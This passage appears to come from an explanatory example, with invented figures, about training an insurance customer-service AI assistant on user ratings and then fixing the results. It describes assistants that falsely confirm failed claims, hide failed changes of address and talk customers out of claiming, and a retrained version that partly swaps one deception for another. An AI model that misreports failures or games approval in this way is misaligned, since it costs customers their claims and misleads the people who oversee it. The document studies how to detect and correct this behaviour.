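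The company restores the old guideline and gives raters the tool logs. An AI helper finds the relevant line in each log and displays it without comment, so raters reach their own verdict. The company then trains two versions on the new ratings, which cover only insurance claims. It keeps two measurements out of training: how often the assistant talks a customer out of claiming after a failure, and how often it hides a failed change of address.

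| Model (invented figures) | Confirms a failed claim | Talks the customer out of claiming | Hides a failed change of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before user ratings | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Trained on user ratings | 30% | 6% | 22% |
| New guideline, raters see only the chat | 27% | 7% | 21% |
| Raters see records, continued from the current model | 5% | 13% | 17% |
| Raters see records, restarted from the earlier checkpoint | 4% | 3% | 6% |

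The last two versions look equally good on the behaviour that raters judged, but they differ on the measurements kept out of training. The continued model has partly switched from false confirmations to discouraging claims, and it still hides failures in a task that the new ratings did not cover. The company therefore chooses the restarted model.

In the new cases where the submission succeeded, the restarted model wrongly warns customers 9% of the time that their claim may have failed, compared with 1% for the model trained on user ratings. Every rated example had involved a failed submission, so a warning had always been correct.

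In 1,000 submissions, 100 fail and 900 succeed. The model trained on user ratings would make 30 false confirmations, talk 6 customers out of claiming and give 9 false warnings, or 45 errors in total. The restarted model would make 4 false confirmations, discourage 3 customers and give 81 false warnings, or 88 errors. The restarted model could still be better, because a false warning leads only to a phone call, while a false confirmation may lose the customer the whole claim. The company then adds successful submissions to the rated examples and restarts once more. On a fresh set of cases, the new model makes 5 false confirmations, discourages 3 customers and gives 18 false warnings per 1,000 submissions, or 26 errors.

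After release, the new model gets a smaller share of thumbs-up ratings than the model that hid failures. The company expected this, because customers dislike hearing that a submission has failed. It does not train on the ratings, but it asks outside raters to read the conversations that customers rated thumbs-down. Many of those customers had wanted to know how to resubmit their claim, and the assistant had not told them. The raters had never penalized this omission, so the company adds it to the guideline.
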